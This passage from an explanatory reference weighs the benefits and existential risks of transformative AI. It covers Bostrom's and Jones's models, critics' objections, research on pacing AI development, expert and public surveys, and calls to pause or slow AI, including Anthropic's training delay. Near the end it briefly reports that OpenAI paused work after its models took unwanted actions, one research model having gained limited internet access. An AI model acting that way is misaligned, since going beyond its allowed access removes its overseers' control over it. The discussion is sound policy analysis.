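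His defence of the exercise is reasonable, but the result is sensitive to its assumptions. One critic suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this assumption lengthens the wait before launch from about 9 years to nearly 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

Häggström also says the paper ignores consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. The surgery comparison is weak on this point because surgeons ask for their patients' consent, and an operation risks only the patient's life.

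Other critics doubted that everyone would get the treatment. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. Killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then count as a small improvement, because the average would be 42 years instead of 40. If the launch killed either everyone or no one, but only one survivor in ten got the treatment, the average after success would be 176 years and the now-or-never threshold would fall to 77%. Some critics also feared outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Bostrom's model and Jones's both give the worst case a value of zero, so neither can represent such outcomes.

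The last objections concern treatments for ageing that don't depend on superintelligence. Critics complained that Bostrom models these treatments only as a side case and never estimates how likely they are. He agreed that progress on them, or on preserving the bodies of the dead for later revival, would be a reason to wait longer. But he said that research on ageing had been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for preservation.

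### Counting future people

Counting future people can reverse the answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose a launch today carries a 20% risk of extinction and a launch in 50 years carries 2%. With Bostrom's figures, people now alive can expect an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years if the launch happens today. If it happens in 50 years, only 29% of them live to see it, and the average is about 420 years. By waiting, each person therefore loses about 700 expected years, or 5.6 trillion years in total for 8 billion people.

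Waiting also raises humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 98%. If N people would be born after a successful launch and live for 1,400 years each, waiting gains 0.18 × 1,400 × N years of life. When N is about 22 billion, less than three times the present population, this gain equals the 5.6 trillion years that waiting loses. With 100 billion future people, the gain is 25 trillion years.

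The example assumes that nothing else destroys humanity in those 50 years. If other dangers had more than an 18% chance of doing so, waiting would be worse for future people as well.

Giving more weight to future people does not always weaken the case for AI, however, because they would also lose its benefits if it were never built. Jones tested this by discounting the future less, in the case where AI brings infinite consumption and γ is 2. Without medical gains, the highest acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there was more to lose. With the death rate halved, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. Part of that rise comes from holding the birth rate constant, so that longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births a year, doubling the length of life justifies a risk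 of up to 50%.

The discount rate may depend on the risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who care about their descendants can partly offset their own deaths by having children, but nothing offsets the extinction of everyone. So the more likely people think extinction is, the less weight they give the future, and the less they gain from preventing it. If the risk is 1% a year, humanity can expect to last about 100 years, and cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points adds 11 years. If it is 10% a year, the same cut adds about a tenth of a year. This helps explain why people neglect such dangers, but it applies to a risk that continues year after year. If the danger comes from a single launch, surviving it secures the whole future.

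### Learning about harms before adopting AI widely

Jones and, in most of his models, Bostrom treat the risk as a known number. But nobody knows how harmful a new kind of AI will be, though this may become clearer with time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that gradually learns about the risks of misuse. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Private firms get the timing wrong when others bear some of the harm.

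Another invented example shows why waiting can be better. A technology has an 80% chance of being safe and bringing benefits of 10 a year for ten years, and a 20% chance of being harmful and doing irreversible damage of 300. Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. If a year of study would reveal whether it is harmful, waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72, because society would lose a year of benefits but adopt the technology only if it was safe.

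Joshua Gans objects in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that regulators may learn about harms only when people use the technology. In the example, regulators would then learn nothing from a year without use, and adopting the technology afterwards would be worth only 12, less than adopting it now. A trial at a tenth of full scale would be worth about 67, because it would reveal the harm while the damage was still only 30. Gans finds that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it.

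Learning by use and learning by waiting both seem important for AI. Schools found out what AI tutors do by trying them, and a school can drop a tutor that doesn't work. Trying a technology to see what it does is much more dangerous when the first serious failure could be irreversible. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning. They recommend limiting how much a company may scale up a technology in each period, with the regulator adjusting the limit as evidence comes in. Of all the rules they consider, this one gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company knows or wants. A company that goes more slowly than the limit because it has seen signs of danger does society no harm, so the regulator only has to stop it from going faster. To set the right limit, the regulator still needs estimates of the benefits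 and dangers much like the ones Jones and Bostrom had to assume.

### Limiting both danger and delay

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival country does not catch up. The example uses judgements from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the step from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The permitted delay extends the time available to 30 months.

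Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If all the company's computing power went into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the work would take about 17 months. This fits into 30 months only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. Below that level, no policy can satisfy both promises.

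One policy that can keep them is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then repeat the development that would have happened at full speed. Because computing power quadruples in that year, development needs only an eighth of the computing power instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the policy reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, because they receive nothing until development ends in month 30.

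Slowing AI development can also raise the risk of catastrophe. In one of Gan's cases, rules that limited research on more capable models would raise it by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing, because dangerous models would be in use for longer.

Gan and Bostrom differ on when to pause. In Gan's main case, a one-year pause reduces risk most at the start of development, lowering it from 75% to 15%. Pausing well into development is better only if later models make safety research much more productive and early knowledge loses its value. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half the early knowledge is lost, the best pause starts after nine months and leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. So Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later depends on how well safety research on today's models applies to later ones.

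These numbers are judgements, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. The paper also does not convert lost services into an equivalent amount of risk, so its results cannot show whether the policy is worthwhile. Giving up 13% of five years of services seems well worth it if the 75% figure is right, but if the risk at full speed were 1%, the same sacrifice would reduce that risk by less than one percentage point.

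Technical mistakes can also change results about delay. Tom Houlden (2024), in an online post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported that an error had kept his program from finding the best pauses, and that pausing was the best choice in some cases with corrected code.

### "Never" and "not now"

The claim that transformative AI would do more harm than good if built now is much weaker than the claim that it would do so whenever it was built. In the invented example near the start of this reference, the expected value of trying to build it was +6 with a 10% chance of catastrophe and −8.5 with a 15% chance. Someone who puts the chance at 15% today and expects safety research to lower it to 10% should oppose building it now and favour building it later.

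Most serious arguments are of this second kind. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if anyone built it soon, seem to want it eventually. They propose a ban with no end date, but Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence after a very long delay. In Bostrom's own model, never building it is the best choice only when the risk starts extremely high and hardly falls with time.

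To argue that transformative AI should never be built, a critic needs to identify a harm that better safety research would not remove. Kulveit and colleagues describe one candidate, a gradual loss of human influence that could happen even if no AI system disobeyed. Another is that many people may not want to live in a world run by machines, however long and comfortable their lives would be. Neither Jones nor Bostrom assigns a value to such preferences.

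A critic who argues for "not now" has to explain what would improve during the delay and how to maintain it. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, a short pause could become permanent, or unused computing power could accumulate and make later progress dangerously fast. Competition also makes a delay harder to maintain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals who each decide when to deploy AGI, and finds that those who worry most about catastrophe and about their rivals' carelessness have the strongest reason to race. A company that believes the world should wait can therefore still race if it expects a less careful rival to deploy first.

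## What experts and the public believe and ask for

Jones and Bostrom had to assume how people weigh longer lives and greater wealth against the risk of catastrophe, but researchers could survey people to find out. Surveys are weak evidence about whether anyone can build transformative AI, since public opinion doesn't determine what is feasible, but they are direct evidence of what people value, which matters for judging whether the technology is worth having. However, in most surveys researchers ask people to predict what AI will do, and they rarely ask how much risk people would accept and in return for what.

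### Researchers on present methods and dates

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 475 AI researchers whether adding computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI. TechSpot reports that 76% thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The result, which Fortune (2025) covered in March, supports the claim that current methods will fall short, but not that AGI is impossible or far off. A researcher who thought AGI needed one more idea and expected it by 2028 could have given the same answer. The survey also predates the coding agents that changed Andrej Karpathy's mind.

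The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). In April and May 2026 it asked them when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as an AI system on the market that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050.

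The 2050 date is easy to misread, because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including it, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since medians of separate answers do not combine exactly.)

The same experts gave AI an average 24% chance of mattering as much as agriculture by 2040, and an 11% chance of mattering as much as the rise of humans. Together, these give roughly a one-in-three chance of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, although the experts' AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by then. The figures differ partly because one is an average and the other a median. Some experts may also expect AI to transform society without meeting the definition of AGI.

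### Economists on growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It described three levels of AI progress by 2030. At the "moderate" level, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days. At the "rapid" level, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

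The average economist gave a 61% chance to one of these two levels, including 14% to the rapid one. Yet the median economist expected growth of only 2.5% a year, or 3.5% if progress was rapid. Assuming rapid progress, the top of the economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 was 7%, far below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Economists as a group accept that AI may become highly capable but doubt that it will change growth much.

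They were more worried about side effects. If progress was rapid, they expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs. They also expected the richest 10% of households to own 80% of the country's wealth.

The experts disagreed about the economy mostly because they had different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, not about how fast AI would improve. Higher benchmark scores will therefore not settle the argument. Some economists pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. That is a good reason for caution, though none of those economies had machines that could do most human work.

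### The chance of catastrophe

The best-known figures on existential catastrophe from AI are already dated. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one question, they asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

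*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of about 50% for existential risk from AI among people who chose to attend a discussion of the subject at Harvard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as predicting a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong.

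These numbers alone are not enough to judge whether AI is worth building, because the acceptable level of risk depends on the benefits. In Jones's model, with risk aversion (γ) set to 2, a 5% existential risk is slightly too high if AI brings only 10% growth, but easily acceptable if it also halves the death rate.

### Whether AI will do more good than harm

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey also asked how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years.

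| Prediction | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will become better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will become worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The 42% does not mean that the other 58% of the public expected harm, because some may have expected little effect or been unsure.

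At least a quarter of the experts must have expected both a positive overall impact and worse relationships, since the two shares add up to 126%. These experts accept a skeptical claim about side effects but reject the claim that AI isn't worth having overall. The public is about as worried as the experts about relationships but sees fewer benefits to offset the harm. Experts may see more benefits because they know more about what AI can do, or because they expect to gain more from it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

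### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have repeatedly underestimated technical progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, though later versions of the problem set may be harder. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 339 experts, whose median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems by 2040, and AI helped solve one in 2026.

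Other forecasters did better. In a survey about 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI found that participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Accuracy on next year's benchmarks therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's date for AGI. Nobody can yet check the economists' forecasts for 2030.

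### Who answers, and what the question says

Only about 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part, though a rival survey had a response rate of only 4%. Of every 100 invited, about eight replied and put the risk of catastrophe at 5% or more. If none of the 85 who did not reply shared that view, it would be a small minority opinion, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt such an extreme bias. The invitation did not mention risk, and researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Separately, people who are not used to probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller.

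The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more than who answers it. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption by employers, yet asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 69 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that asking about the same definition in different ways can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

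Many respondents also have something at stake. Fortune observed that company leaders' predictions of early AGI help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. Academics who work on other methods have reason to hope that larger models won't be enough, and office workers have reason to hope that AI won't replace them. These interests are a reason to give more weight to people with a record of accurate forecasts, though they don't make an answer wrong.

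### Demands to prohibit or slow AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous uses of technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". This is a "not now" version of the net-value claim. The second condition would make public opinion part of the decision, as would Häggström's demand for majority consent.

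AI company employees asked for less. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 of them, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. In the text given in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by SmarterX). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. A person could sign the statement without believing that AI's risks exceed its benefits, because the option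 to slow down is useful to anyone who is unsure.

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project had gone further that month, proposing to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open about their work, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

OpenAI paused work twice because its own models had taken unwanted actions. The two-week pause in August followed the Hugging Face break-in. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reported that it had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited internet access. Both pauses were based on a claim about the side effects of particular systems, and OpenAI resumed work after each.

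| Demand or decision | Claim it rests on | What it asks for or does |
|---|---|---|
| Call for prohibition, October 2025 | Net value: superintelligence is too dangerous to build now | No development until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Possible negative net value if automated research outruns control | Government support for tools to slow development |
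| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Side effects: its models did things it did not want | Temporary halts to some of its own work |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Net value depends on how carefully companies build AI | A later start for one model, and new laws for all companies |

None of the four depends on the claim that transformative AI is infeasible. The first two and Anthropic's delay make sense only if much more powerful AI may come soon.

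### What Anthropic's delay achieves

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic mainly wanted to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

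Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Most progress continues during the delay because Anthropic keeps doing its other research. He expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it while AI takes over AI research, postponing the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

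Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach a similar result for superintelligence, estimating that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. But they used the same AI Futures Project model, so their estimate is not independent support. They also note that Amodei had hoped pacing would provide an extra year or two, while the 60-day wait he proposes as a legal minimum would provide about four months.

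Häggström (2026) is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop.

Two to three days is a fair measure of how little the delay slows AI, but slowing AI was not its main purpose. If six more weeks of work made the next model much harder to steal or more reliable, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet judge whether the work had either effect.

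### Competition and forgone benefits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a full pause, calling it "infeasible and undesirable." His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He rejects the comparison of AI to a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster because he says developers can change the odds.

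The benefits Amodei (2026) describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* are mainly medical. He writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies that about 425,000 people would die during a delay of two and a half days. That is the most lives the delay could lose, since it assumes AI would have prevented every death. This loss would be terrible, but it is about one in 19,000 of the people now alive. If the delay lowered the chance of extinction by 0.006 percentage points, it would save more lives on average than it lost. The argument from forgone benefits is much stronger against a delay of decades.

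Competition is a harder problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI companies increasingly agree a slowdown may be necessary, but that none can slow down alone without losing ground to competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

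Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same small lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, more than the United States can gain by slowing down on its own, so it needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume it slowly only if negotiations failed. Neither man can point to much evidence for what his plan depends on, which is China's response in Lifland's case and safety research succeeding within a lead of months in Amodei's.

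Improve the News summarises another objection, that a pause makes AI more dangerous because people learn to defend against misuse by working with real systems. This has some force against a ban on all AI research, but little against Anthropic's delay, because researchers can still study every existing model during it.

### Alliances between opposite doubts

People who think AI is too weak and people who think it is too dangerous often want the same things for different reasons. Both may distrust what companies say about their products and want fewer data centres. The table shows roughly where typical members of each group would agree.

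| Policy | Thinks AI is weak and oversold | Thinks AI is too dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests before release | Yes, to expose exaggerated claims | Yes, to find dangerous abilities |
| Fewer new data centres | Yes, to save electricity and money | Yes, to slow the most advanced models |
| Limits on AI in schools and hospitals | Yes, until trials show a benefit | Not a priority |
| Waiting periods before new models do AI research | Pointless | Yes, and longer than 14 days |
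| Ban on superintelligence | A distraction that advertises the companies' products | The most important demand |

Experts disagree mainly about where the danger lies. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think safety rules such as those for medical devices already slow its adoption where mistakes are most serious. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes their example of a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Hospital rules can stop such a tool from harming patients, but they would do nothing about an AI that became dangerous inside the company training it, so people who fear that outcome want limits on research as well as on use.

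New evidence can also split the alliance. If AI stopped improving, the case for banning superintelligence would weaken, while people who think AI is oversold would feel vindicated and might press harder for limits on its use. If AI began to do messy work reliably, those skeptics would lose their main complaint, and supporters of a ban would become more alarmed.
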